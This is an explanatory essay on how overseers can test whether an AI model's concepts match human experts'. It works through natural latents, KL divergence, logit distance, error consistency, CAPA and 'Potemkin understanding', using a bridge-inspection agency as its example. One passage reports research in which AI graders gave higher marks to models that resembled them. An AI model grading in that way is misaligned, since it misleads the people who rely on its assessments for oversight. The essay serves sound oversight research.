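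With a message of n bits and a mixing weight of 2⁻ᵐ, the same construction gives a divergence of about m bits and errors of about n × 2⁻ᵐ. Since n can grow almost as fast as 2ᵐ before the errors become noticeable, the gap between the latents can be exponentially larger than the divergence between the forecasts. A small KL divergence therefore does not guarantee similar latents.

Alice and Bob's 50-bit divergence means they differ by a factor of about 2⁵⁰ on the probability of every possible outcome, and the post concedes that their distributions are intuitively very different. One commenter wondered whether anything had gone wrong, since a short paper with a decisive experiment can completely change how neuroscientists model the brain. But an overseer could see the same disagreement reported as a tiny number, because developers usually quote a language model's prediction error per token.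 Spread over the two million bits in the two strings, 50 bits comes to 0.000025 per bit. If the cable were one item in a test of a thousand, and Alice and Bob agreed exactly on the others, their divergence would average 0.05 bits per item.

*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* points out that an experiment can resolve the disagreement, because the two agents make different predictions. Here they need only compare the first hundred bits at each end. If the bits match, either the cable works, which Bob had given a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or the match is a coincidence with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Bob now gives odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1 that the cable works. He and Alice will agree almost perfectly about the remaining 999,900 bits, and the message becomes the natural latent for both of them.

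### Agreement by selection

Restricting the domain to cases where the input equals the output also makes Alice and Bob agree, without giving either a reason to change their mind. Both then consider all matching pairs equally likely and all other pairs impossible, so the KL divergence drops from 50 bits to zero. This domain seems ideal for a certificate.

But "input equals output" is a condition on both observables jointly, and selecting on such a condition can break mediation. Before the restriction, the two strings were independent given Bob's empty latent, apart from a billionth of a bit. After it, the strings share a million bits, and his latent explains none of them. The theorem no longer applies, and the message still can't be computed from Bob's latent. A light restriction on each string separately wouldn't have produced the agreement. For example, if the domain includes only cases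 where both strings begin with a zero, Alice and Bob still differ by about 50 bits.

The hundred-bit test also checks for a match, but on bits that Alice and Bob no longer have to predict, and Bob changes his model in response. An agency can likewise test its instruments first and then compare forecasts for later readings.

### Two proposed repairs

One repair is for Alice and Bob each to construct a latent by "resampling", which means replacing every observable with a fresh draw from its distribution given all the others. Alice draws a new X₁ given X₂ and a new X₂ given X₁, and the two draws together are her latent. Since she trusts the cable, her draws almost always reproduce the message. Bob's draws are almost always noise, but each has a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of copying the string at the other end.

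The two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about the strings. Alice and Bob disagree about which values of the latent will turn up, but they now largely agree about what any given value would imply. Their forecasts given the latent differ by only about 100 bits on average. A commenter suggested that people do something similar with two incompatible hypotheses, keeping a separate picture of the world for each and trying to find out which is right without blending them.

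*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* proves that this works for any pair of distributions, but with a weak bound. Let D be the KL divergence between the two agents' forecasts for n observables. Each resampled observable can add at most another D, so the divergence over the observables and the latent together is at most (n + 1)D. On average, the forecasts given the latent can't differ by more than that. For the cable, this allows 150 bits. The post calls the bound mediocre because it grows with the number of observables, and recommends working with only a few at a time. That would suit an agency that has grouped its data into strain readings and crack counts. But the agency would also need a reason to think that a trained network's internal variables resemble a resampled latent, and the proof doesn't provide one.

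The other repair works directly with the data instead of the agents' separate probability distributions. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* imagines a customer who points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The customer and the bartender both understand the world by looking for the shortest program that reproduces what they have seen, and the question is why they should arrive at the same category of drink. The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string x, and K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that computes y from x.

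Let x₁, …, xₙ be strings that describe individual drinks. A latent is now a string Λ that helps to generate all of them, with a separate string of details for each drink. It mediates if Λ and all the details together are within ε bits of the shortest description of the whole collection. It is redundant if Λ and the details for any one drink are within ε′ bits of the shortest description of that drink alone. If Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant, then

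K(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where x is the whole collection and O means "up to a constant factor". A short program therefore turns Bob's latent into Alice's.

Tiny mixtures do no harm here because the agents are compressing strings that they have seen. If the strings at the two ends of the cable match, storing the message once is shorter, whatever anyone believed about the cable beforehand. The agents may use different programming languages, but this adds only the length of a program that simulates one in the other. According to a reply in the discussion of *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, the difference between the agents' priors, in bits, adds to the error. Fifty bits of initial disagreement would then add about 50 bits to the error, not a million.

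A reader of the later natural latents paper doubted that this gets around the problem, since both agents must observe the same data points. That objection seems right for the agency, because the model may have learned from maintenance records that the engineers never saw, and the theorem does not cover two agents with different data. Nobody could check the theorem's conditions exactly either, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Another commenter noted that the post has no rigorous examples of such latents and sketched a construction that would probably provide some.

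### What exact agreement guarantees for neural networks

For neural networks, researchers can ask the same question about the last layer, where the mathematics is simple. The network turns an input x into a representation f(x), a vector of m numbers. It also has a vector g(y) for each possible output y, such as a word or a type of object. The logit of y is the dot product f(x)·g(y), and the network's probabilities are

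p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y′. Many language models and image classifiers have this form.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from an established theorem called linear identifiability. If two such networks give every output the same probability for every input x, then their representations f and f′ satisfy f(x) = A f′(x) for some fixed invertible matrix A, so they are the same apart from a linear change of coordinates.

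The proof is short. The ratio between two outputs' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If the networks agree, then for every output y and a fixed reference output y₀,

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

Choosing m suitable outputs gives m equations for the m numbers in f(x), and solving them expresses f(x) as a fixed matrix times f′(x).

The outputs are suitable if the difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) point in m independent directions. This is half of the theorem's diversity condition. The other half is that the inputs' representations also span all m dimensions. A network needs more outputs than dimensions to satisfy the condition, and language models easily have enough. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and a representation of roughly a thousand numbers.

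In some ways this guarantee is better than the one for natural latents, because the concept doesn't have to be redundant, and if a linear probe can read it from one network, another linear probe can read it from the other. But both parties must be networks of this form with the same outputs and the same number of dimensions. A panel of engineers is not a network, so the theorem can't show that a network's concept matches the panel's. The theorem is more useful as a favorable test case, because if close predictions don't guarantee a match even between two networks of the same kind, an overseer shouldn't expect them to guarantee one between a network and a person.

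### A domain that is too narrow

The inputs must span the representation, which is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a limited domain. Suppose one network represents each bridge by two numbers, (wear, cold), and a second uses (wear, road salt). Both predict whether the crack survey will find no, some or severe cracks, using the output vectors (−1, −1), (0, 1) and (1, 0) for these results.

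If the domain includes only inland bridges in a mild climate, where cold and road salt are both zero, every bridge has the representation (wear, 0) in both networks. The networks make identical forecasts, and further testing in this domain could not tell them apart. But all the representations lie on a line, so the agreement only shows that the networks represent wear in the same way.

The difference appears for bridges off that line. For an unworn bridge without road salt where cold is 2, the first network has logits of −2, 2 and 0, and gives "some cracks" a probability of 87%. In the second network all three logits are zero, so each result has a probability of one third. A probe that reads the effect of cold from the second number in the first network would read road salt if applied to the second network.

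Shrinking a domain therefore makes agreement easier but can make it less informative. Even five hundred bridges test only one direction of the representation if they differ only in wear. An overseer with access to the network can check for this by collecting its representations of the bridges in the domain and counting the directions in which those representations vary appreciably.

### Small KL divergence, unrelated representations

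Linear identifiability also requires the predictions to agree exactly. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two networks' predictions can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence without the networks having similar representations. In a two-dimensional version of their construction, the first network's output vectors all have length ρ and are arranged like the hours on a clock face, with the inputs that belong to each label clustered around its vector. The second network is the same except that the labels are shuffled around the clock, and each cluster moves with its label.

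Every input keeps the same angle to its own label's vector, so both networks give the same top answer. Only the labels' neighbors differ, so "cat" might be between "dog" and "horse" in one network and between "ship" and "truck" in the other. For some shuffles, no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

Lengthening the output vectors makes both networks more confident. The wrong labels' probabilities shrink toward zero, so the networks' disagreement about those labels adds less to the KL divergence. In a simulation, increasing ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001 without moving the representations. Nielsen and colleagues compared the representations using the mean canonical correlation, which averages the correlations between pairs of directions, one in each representation, chosen to be as strongly correlated as possible. A value of 1 means that the representations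 are linear transformations of each other, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The mean correlation never rose above 0.001.

They also looked for the effect in normally trained networks, using image classifiers with two-dimensional representations trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Two training runs reached almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their representations had a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. The "truck" cluster was between "automobile" and "ship" in one network and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other, much like the shuffled clock.

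This pair is weaker evidence than the construction, because the networks' predictions differed substantially despite their similar scores. The KL divergence between them was about 1.13, nearly as large as the loss. The result is a reason for caution when comparing models by accuracy or loss, but it doesn't show that training produces networks with nearly identical predictions and different representations. The networks' representations also had only two dimensions, which is very few for ten categories. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar predictions and more similar representations, so large models may do better than the theory guarantees.

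### Why very small probabilities matter

KL divergence can be small despite these differences because it weights each outcome by its probability. Suppose the engineers give a bridge a one in 1,000 chance of losing a girder this year and the model gives it one in a million. The KL divergence from the engineers' forecast to the model's is about 0.006 (in natural-log units, as for the networks here), about the same as between forecasts of 50% and 55%. Yet with 500 such bridges, the engineers expect to lose a girder about every two years, while the model's forecast implies one every 2,000 years. Both would still give "no failure" as the top answer for every bridge.

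*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing logits directly. For each input, each network's logits are shifted to average zero across the outputs, and the squared differences between the two networks' logits are added up. The squared logit distance, d², is the average of this sum over inputs. It is about 24 for the two girder forecasts and 0.02 for the forecasts of 50% and 55%.

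They prove that d² is always at least twice the KL divergence, so a small logit distance guarantees a small divergence. The reverse holds only if there is a floor τ, below 1/3, under every probability that either network gives. In that case

d² ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) × KL.

The factor in front is very large when τ is small. With a floor of 1%, it is about 8,500. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, since the probabilities must add up to one. The factor is then at least 23 million, and the KL divergence would have to be below about 0.00000004 to guarantee a squared logit distance under 1. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on τ is as good as possible apart from the logarithms, so a better proof wouldn't remove this problem.

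A small logit distance does control the representations. For networks with m dimensions,

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ),

where μ is the variance of the first network's logits in the weakest of the m directions that they use. This also puts a number on the problem of narrow domains. With two dimensions and d² = 0.02, the guaranteed correlation is 0.99 if μ is 1, but zero if μ is 0.01. In the domain of mild inland bridges μ is exactly zero, and the bound doesn't apply.

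The result most relevant to an overseer bounds how much accuracy is lost when reading a concept from the other network. Suppose a linear probe on one network gives the right probability for each of a concept's values. Then some linear probe on the other network gives probabilities whose average KL divergence from the right ones is at most ½‖A‖²d². Here A describes how to build the probe's weights from the network's output vectors, and ‖A‖ measures how much A can magnify a difference in logits. The guarantee is therefore good for concepts closely tied to what the network predicts, but poor for concepts that the probe can reach only by heavily amplifying small differences between logits.

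### What a copied model keeps

Nielsen and colleagues tested this with distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher network's predictions. One of their datasets, SUB, has 38,400 generated pictures of birds from 33 species. Each picture has one of 33 altered attributes, such as an unusual breast color or beak shape. The teachers learned to recognize the species and the attribute from a ten-dimensional representation. The students learned to match the teacher's predictions by minimizing either KL divergence or one of two versions of the logit distance. Finally, the researchers used linear probes to try to recover the attributes from each network's representation.

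| Network | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy (probe) | Mean canonical correlation with teacher | KL divergence from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The KL-trained student was slightly better than its teacher at naming species but had lost nearly all the information about attributes that a linear probe could use. Random guessing would get 3% of the attributes right. Checking only the species predictions would not have revealed the loss. When Nielsen and colleagues varied the size of the students' representations, KL-trained students matched the teacher's species accuracy with only three dimensions, and extra dimensions barely improved their attribute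 accuracy. The students trained on logits needed at least six dimensions to match the teacher on species, and their attribute accuracy rose as the representation grew.

The KL-trained student had the largest KL divergence on the test pictures, about four times that of the others, even though it had been trained to reduce KL divergence. Its predictions were worse copies by either measure, so the table doesn't show different concepts behind nearly equal predictions. The experiment shows that species accuracy is a poor guide to concepts, but it can't separate the effect of KL divergence from that of logit distance.

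CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, gives a cleaner comparison. KL-trained students and students trained on absolute logit differences had similar divergences from the teacher, 1.29 and 1.33, but their mean canonical correlations with the teacher were 0.52 and 0.77. Both divergences are large, though. The nearest thing to a trained student with a small divergence comes from an artificial task with seven labels, where KL-trained students had a divergence of 0.046 and a correlation of 0.58. On that task, the students trained on logits were closer to the teacher by both measures, with divergences below 0.01 and correlations above 0.99.

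All these networks are small, and Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work. They also warn that if a teacher's very small probabilities are mostly noise, a student trained to reduce its logit distance from the teacher will learn the noise too.

### What an overseer should measure

That warning applies even more to people. An engineer may be able to tell whether the chance of a girder failure is nearer 1% or 10%, but will have little basis for choosing between one in a million and one in ten million. A logit distance between the panel and the model would then depend mostly on the answers the panel is least sure of. Merging rare outcomes into broader categories would help, but it would also reduce the number of directions the comparison can test. If every category must have a probability of at least 5%, a single question can have at most 20 categories, which can fix at most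 19 dimensions of a representation.

The safety director should still look at ratios of probabilities, at least for the outcomes that bear on soundness. For each bridge, she can list the factor by which the panel and the model differ on a girder failure, a buckled plate or a severe crack survey, and then examine the largest factors as well as the average. If she also uses KL divergence, she should ask for the total over each bridge's whole record, because dividing it by the number of readings can hide a disagreement like the one about the cable. She should also ask how many directions of the model's representation the bridges in the domain exercise, since this limits what even perfect agreement could establish.

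For rare outcomes, conditional forecasts are probably more useful than direct ones. The director can ask the panel and the model how likely a girder is to fail if a crack already runs halfway through it. The answers might be 20% and 30%, and engineers can judge probabilities of that size much better than one in a million. A large gap would suggest that the two sides understand failure differently. The same approach works for the cable. Alice and Bob disagree enormously about whether the strings will match, but once they learn whether the first hundred bits match, they agree about the rest. Their disagreement is about whether the cable works. If the panel and the model differ only in the probability they give to a deep crack, the agency can send someone to inspect the girder.

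## Measuring agreement between people and a model

The safety director needs forecasts that the engineers and the model made separately. If the engineers have already seen the model's numbers, she can learn very little from their agreement with it.

### Collecting the forecasts

The director would first define the observables precisely enough to prevent later arguments: which gauge, over which months, and what reading counts as high. She would also decide in advance how far apart two forecasts must be to count as a disagreement. Suppose she requires the odds to differ by more than a factor of two. A forecast of 10% would then agree with one of 18% but not with one of 19%.

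Next, the director would pick cases at random from the domain and give each engineer the drawings and maintenance records. The engineers would write down their probabilities alone, before seeing the model's forecasts or each other's, because people who have just read a figure of 12% tend to give answers near 12%. They could then discuss the cases and revise their forecasts if they wanted to, but she should keep the first set.

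The director then gives the model the same records. She can get a probability from it by reading off the probability it gives to "high" as the next word, or by asking it to write a percentage. The two methods may give different results, and so may two wordings of the same question, so she should use the method and wording the agency will use in practice.

The director should also ask the model about each bridge more than once. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten language models on pairs of related prompts and repeated 200 of the tests five times each without changing anything. On average, 92% of a test's runs gave the most common result for that test. If the bridge model varied as much, a single run per bridge would differ from the model's usual answer about 8% of the time, which would obscure the small rates of disagreement she hopes to measure.

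### Whose predictions count as human

In the theory of natural latents, Alice has one consistent set of probabilities, so a single engineer matches her best. But any one engineer has quirks, and an agency would normally prefer the average of a panel, which tends to forecast better than most of its members.

An average of people's forecasts can misrepresent their concepts. Suppose one engineer gives a bridge a 90% chance of a high strain reading and a 90% chance of a bad crack survey, while a colleague gives each a 10% chance. Both treat the two results as independent. Their average forecast is a 41% chance that both results are bad, a 41% chance that neither is, and a 9% chance of each mixed result, the same numbers as for the truck and the two strain gauges. The average contains a strong correlation between strain and cracks that neither engineer believes in. It comes only from uncertainty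 about which engineer is right. A model could match this average perfectly and share neither engineer's view of the bridge. The director can use the average for a good forecast, but to study concepts she should compare the model with each engineer separately.

The director also has to decide which tools the engineers may use, and the model itself can't be one of them. An engineer with structural analysis software can forecast well in a much wider domain than one with a pencil. That helps, because the proposal to certify a concept requires people to predict nearly as well as the model. But if the engineer just copies a number from the software, the director has measured agreement between the software and the model, and the engineer's own idea of soundness may have played no part.

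Disagreement among people limits how closely a model can match all of them. If two engineers give different yes-or-no answers for 5% of bridges, a model that differs from the first engineer on only 0.1% must differ from the second on at least 4.9%. Experts often differ by more. For *ConceptKT* (2026), a dataset of students' mathematical work, three specialists in mathematics education identified which concepts each student was missing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.63, compared with 0.68 for the easier job of identifying which concepts each problem tested. *ConceptKT* settled the differences by majority vote, which is reasonable for building a dataset, but a model that matched every label would still differ from the individual specialists fairly often. An overseer should therefore report how well people agree with each other alongside how well the model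 agrees with them.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose an engineer and the model agree on all of 3,000 cases drawn at random from the domain. If they disagreed 0.1% of the time, the chance of seeing no disagreements would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate of disagreement is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, when there are no disagreements, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3 divided by the number of cases.

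If she finds six disagreements, the observed rate is 0.2% and the upper bound on the true rate rises to about 0.4%. If the true rate were 0.4%, she would expect 12 disagreements and would see six or fewer slightly less than 5% of the time.

These bounds assume that the cases are independent, which may not be true for an agency with only several hundred bridges. Its 3,000 cases might be ten forecasts for each of 300 bridges. If a disagreement about one forecast usually means a disagreement about all ten, the agency effectively has 300 cases, and perfect agreement limits the rate of disagreement only to 1%. Collecting forecasts for every bridge the agency owns would eliminate sampling error for those forecasts, but the agreement might not carry over to next year's. An overall bound can also hide a higher rate of disagreement about some types of bridges. If only 30 of the 3,000 cases involve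 badly cracked bridges, perfect agreement limits the rate of disagreement about such bridges only to about 10%.

Sampling can't practically rule out very rare differences. To rule out a difference that occurs once in 2⁵⁰ cases, the director would need about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ agreements in a row, which would take more than 100 million years at one per second. When the difference is in the probabilities themselves, as with the million-bit cable, a single question about the right probability would reveal it. But somebody has to think of that question, and no sample size can guarantee that anyone will.

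### Agreement that happens by chance

High agreement can be uninformative if most cases are easy. Suppose the panel and the model each predict whether the next survey will find a severe crack, and each turns out to be right for 95% of bridges. They are both right or both wrong for 93% of bridges. For 1,000 bridges, the results look like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Panel right | 915 | 35 |
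| Panel wrong | 35 | 15 |

Agreement of 93% is only 2.5 percentage points above what chance would produce between two parties who were each right 95% of the time and had nothing else in common. They would both be right for 0.95², or 90.25%, of bridges and both be wrong for 0.05², or 0.25%, so they would agree on 90.5%.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

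Here kappa is (0.93 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.26. A kappa of 1 would mean that the panel and the model made all their mistakes on the same bridges, and 0 would mean that their mistakes were unrelated. In the table, each made 50 mistakes, and they share 15 of them, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced this use of kappa, under the name "error consistency", to test whether image classifiers see as people do. Ten people looked at each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. The most informative pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these, the average kappa was 0.331 between pairs of people, but only 0.068 between people and a standard network called ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, did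 no better with people, at 0.066, but its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711. Despite its design, its errors were much more like those of a standard network than like people's.

Those networks are long out of date, but the agreement between people is still a useful baseline. The bridge model's 0.26 looks poor against a perfect score of 1, but quite good if two of the agency's engineers typically reach 0.33 with each other.

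Two systems that make similar mistakes may still use different methods. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that take different steps but always return the same list. They treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that when two parties are equally accurate, kappa is the share of results that one would have to copy from the other, if the rest were independent. The bridge model's score is what we would see if it copied the panel for about 26% of bridges. We would see the same score if the engineers had adopted the model's answers for 26% of bridges, which is a good reason to collect their forecasts before they see the model's answers.

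Kappa is also noisy when both parties are very accurate, because it depends on a small number of mistakes. With the 1,000 bridges in the table, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.14 to 0.38 by a standard approximation. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 cases, with accuracy of around 75% and no higher than 90%. They recalculated a well-known comparison of 52 image models with people and confirmed that people resemble one another more than the models resemble people. Resampling the data changed the overall ranking of the models fairly little. But each model's confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbors, so many of the reported differences between models could have been noise.

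A bigger difficulty for oversight is that a model can get a low kappa because it is more accurate than people. Suppose the panel is right 90% of the time and the model 99%. Even if the panel is also wrong about every bridge the model gets wrong, kappa can't exceed 0.17. If the model never makes a mistake, kappa is zero however accurate the panel is. Klein and colleagues suggest choosing cases that people get right exactly half of the time, which makes kappa equal to the share of copied results whatever the model's accuracy. This works for questions with many possible answers, but on a yes-or-no question about cracks, an engineer who is right half of the time is doing no better than guessing, which leaves little of a human concept to compare with the model's.

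### Using the probabilities

Error consistency has two other limitations. It counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ, and it uses only each party's top answer, so forecasts of 49% and 51% can count as opposites while forecasts of 51% and 99% count as identical. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure called CAPA, designed to remove both limitations.

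CAPA keeps the form of kappa but changes both ingredients. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two parties give to each option and adds up the products. The result is the chance that they would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own forecast. The average over all questions is the observed agreement:

observed = average of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option).

For chance agreement, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the two parties give to the correct option. The formula assumes that unrelated parties spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options:

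chance = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1).

CAPA is then (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), as before. For questions with two options and all-or-nothing forecasts, it reduces to error consistency.

CAPA can be low even when two forecasts are identical, so an overseer should not use it to judge whether forecasts match. Suppose the panel and the model both give every bridge a 30% chance of a severe crack, and 30% of the bridges have one. CAPA is then only about 0.14, because two random draws from a 70–30 forecast often differ. Goel and colleagues' motivation for CAPA has a similar problem. Forecasts of 49% and 51% are nearly the same, but their observed agreement is 0.500, slightly lower than the 0.510 for forecasts of 51% and 99%. CAPA is better suited to multiple-choice questions that both parties answer confidently, where it matters which wrong answer they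 choose. For the engineers' uncertain forecasts, probability ratios or the logit distance are more direct measures.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare language models. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, and measured how similar each model was to others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers also had nine models grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% on the multiple-choice version against the small Qwen model's 41%.

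This matters if the agency considers saving money by using a second AI model instead of the engineers. The two models might agree closely because they make the same mistakes, so the director would learn little from their agreement about how people think of soundness. The study used models available in early 2025 and can't show why their errors are similar, but it is enough evidence to consider agreement between models a poor substitute for agreement with people.

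### Tests designed for people

So far the director has sampled forecasts from the domain. She might prefer to give the model an exam. Engineers get their licenses by answering a limited number of questions, and the agency trusts them with bridges that were not on the exam.

*Position* (2025) argues that scores on tests designed for people lose their meaning when researchers give the tests to language models. Test designers calibrate their questions on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, which doesn't include language models. The trait a test measures also may not exist in the same form in a model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) asks researchers to establish "measurement invariance" before they compare people's scores with a model's, which means showing that the questions relate to the underlying trait in the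 same way for both. Even if an engineer and a model both rate a bridge's soundness as 7 out of 10, their ratings could measure different things.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn this objection into a definition and an experiment. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and they call the correct interpretation f*. People can misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, so a few questions are enough to reveal a misunderstanding. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake with every haiku, so a single example is enough to reveal it.

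A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S that a person can answer correctly only if their interpretation of the concept is the correct one, f*. Good exams work because they contain keystones. But if a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it can answer every question in S correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. This is called "potemkin understanding", after the fake Potemkin villages.

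"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. It used a correct definition as the keystone, meaning the answer that would indicate understanding in a person. It then asked the models to use the same concepts to classify examples, write examples under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a missing line with one that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that its line didn't rhyme.

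The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks, and it gave the wrong classification about 28% of the time. The reported rate for classification was 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that random guessing would score 1.

The researchers acknowledge that a single definition is a weak test. They added classification questions to the keystone and checked whether models that passed this longer test could then answer ten more questions about the concept. The classification questions improved the results only modestly.

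They also ran an automated version. A model that had answered a benchmark question correctly wrote five related questions and answered them, then graded its answers in a separate query. It also wrote and graded deliberately flawed answers, so that a grader could not do well by approving everything. The grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time, which the researchers again doubled, to 0.62. They call this a lower bound because every mismatch means that either the answer or the grade was wrong, while some errors will escape the grader. That reasoning supports 31% as a lower bound on how often something went wrong, but not clearly on how often a model misunderstood the concept, because a slip in arithmetic would count too.

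### Replies to the Potemkin experiment

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that students regularly memorize definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't show that a person understands a concept either. It also argues that the doubling inflates the failure rates and that the experiment lacked a human baseline. But the reply halves all the rates, when the researchers had doubled only the classification figures in that part of the study, so the 40% failure rates for writing and editing stand. The reply accepts that people would probably not fail 20–30% of the time, and that the results are some evidence that language models generalize badly.

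The missing baseline is the most serious of these objections. The theory is about mistakes that no person would make, but Mancoridis and colleagues support that part only with examples of failures that they think people would avoid. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) suggests why an overseer should check whether people make the same mistakes. It tested whether models could spot altered definitions of technical terms. All the models missed the problem in 69 definitions, and in 62 of those the alteration had damaged the definition's structure, for example by removing a necessary part. One definition of "conversational" no longer said that the interaction was between a user and a system. According to the study, people would also find such gaps difficult. In another case, a model supplied the missing part in its own reasoning and then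 accepted the incomplete definition as correct, as a careful engineer might well do with a colleague's hasty note.

The gap between stating a rule and applying it persists in newer models. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested open reasoning models on visual puzzles grouped by concept, such as "above and below" or "center". The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% right, and the models often failed to consistently apply a rule they had inferred to further test cases. These models are much smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026, though, so the bridge model might do considerably better.

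Choosing a more self-consistent model may not reduce mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues had found that models often rejected their own examples of a concept, with mismatches ranging from about 2% of cases for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. In a follow-up, Mancoridis and Hitzig used 12 tests to measure self-consistency across 491 concepts for ten models, most of them newer. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. The more self-consistent models repeated more of a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, even after the researchers controlled for the models' medical knowledge.

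The comparison doesn't show that consistency causes errors. It covers only ten models, and the link weakens a lot without the one test, out of 12, that checks whether a model approves answers with incomplete reasoning. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. A bridge model could apply "structurally sound" the same way every time and be wrong every time, so the director can't replace the engineers' forecasts with a test of the model's consistency.

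She can avoid much of the keystone problem by going back to random sampling. An exam relies on the assumption that models misunderstand things in the way people do, whereas the bound from 3,000 random cases applies to further cases drawn in the same way, however strange the model's internals are. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that, on benchmarks in general, a model that scores 95% on one random sample of questions should score about 95% on another. But the bound covers only the kinds of cases she sampled. If they were all forecasts of strain and cracks, she has learned nothing about whether the model can say which repair would make a bridge sound, even though an engineer who forecast as well could probably answer that too. She would have to include questions about repairs in the sample and give the same questions to the engineers to learn how often people get them wrong.

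## Finding where the agreement ends

If the predictions match on all 3,000 random cases, the safety director can put the overall rate of disagreement at no more than about 0.1%, but the limit for any one type of bridge is much looser.

Suppose the domain contains 20 types of bridge, with 150 cases of each. By the same rule of thumb, the upper bound for any one type is 3/150, or 2%. Each of the 20 bounds can have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 64%. To be 95% confident in all 20 together, the director needs 99.75% confidence in each, which raises the bounds to about 4%. Lowering them all to 0.1% would take about 6,000 cases of each type, or 120,000 in total. If she also wants to separate five climates, the original sample is split into 100 groups of 30 cases, and the bounds rise to about 22% for the same 95% confidence in all of them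 together.

She can only do this for groups she has thought of. Suppose the model's predictions differ from the engineers' for every bridge with a certain kind of weld, and such bridges make up one in 10,000 cases. A random sample of 3,000 has a 26% chance of including at least one. To find a boundary like that, she has to look for disagreements deliberately.

### How abruptly agreement can stop

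Agreement can end very close to familiar cases. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of their last layer and the order of the training examples. On new sentence pairs like those in the training data, each copy matched the human labels 83.6% to 84.8% of the time. On average, two copies gave the same answer for 93.1% of the pairs.

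The researchers then tried sentences in which the subject and object were swapped. If the doctor visited the lawyer, it doesn't follow that the lawyer visited the doctor. The best copy got 66.2% of these right, and the worst got none. Many copies had apparently learned the shortcut of assuming that a sentence follows if all its words appear in the first one. The shortcut works well enough on ordinary pairs that the ordinary test score didn't show which copies relied on it. Results were reasonably consistent across copies, however, in five of the six broad categories of unfamiliar sentences that McCoy and colleagues tested.

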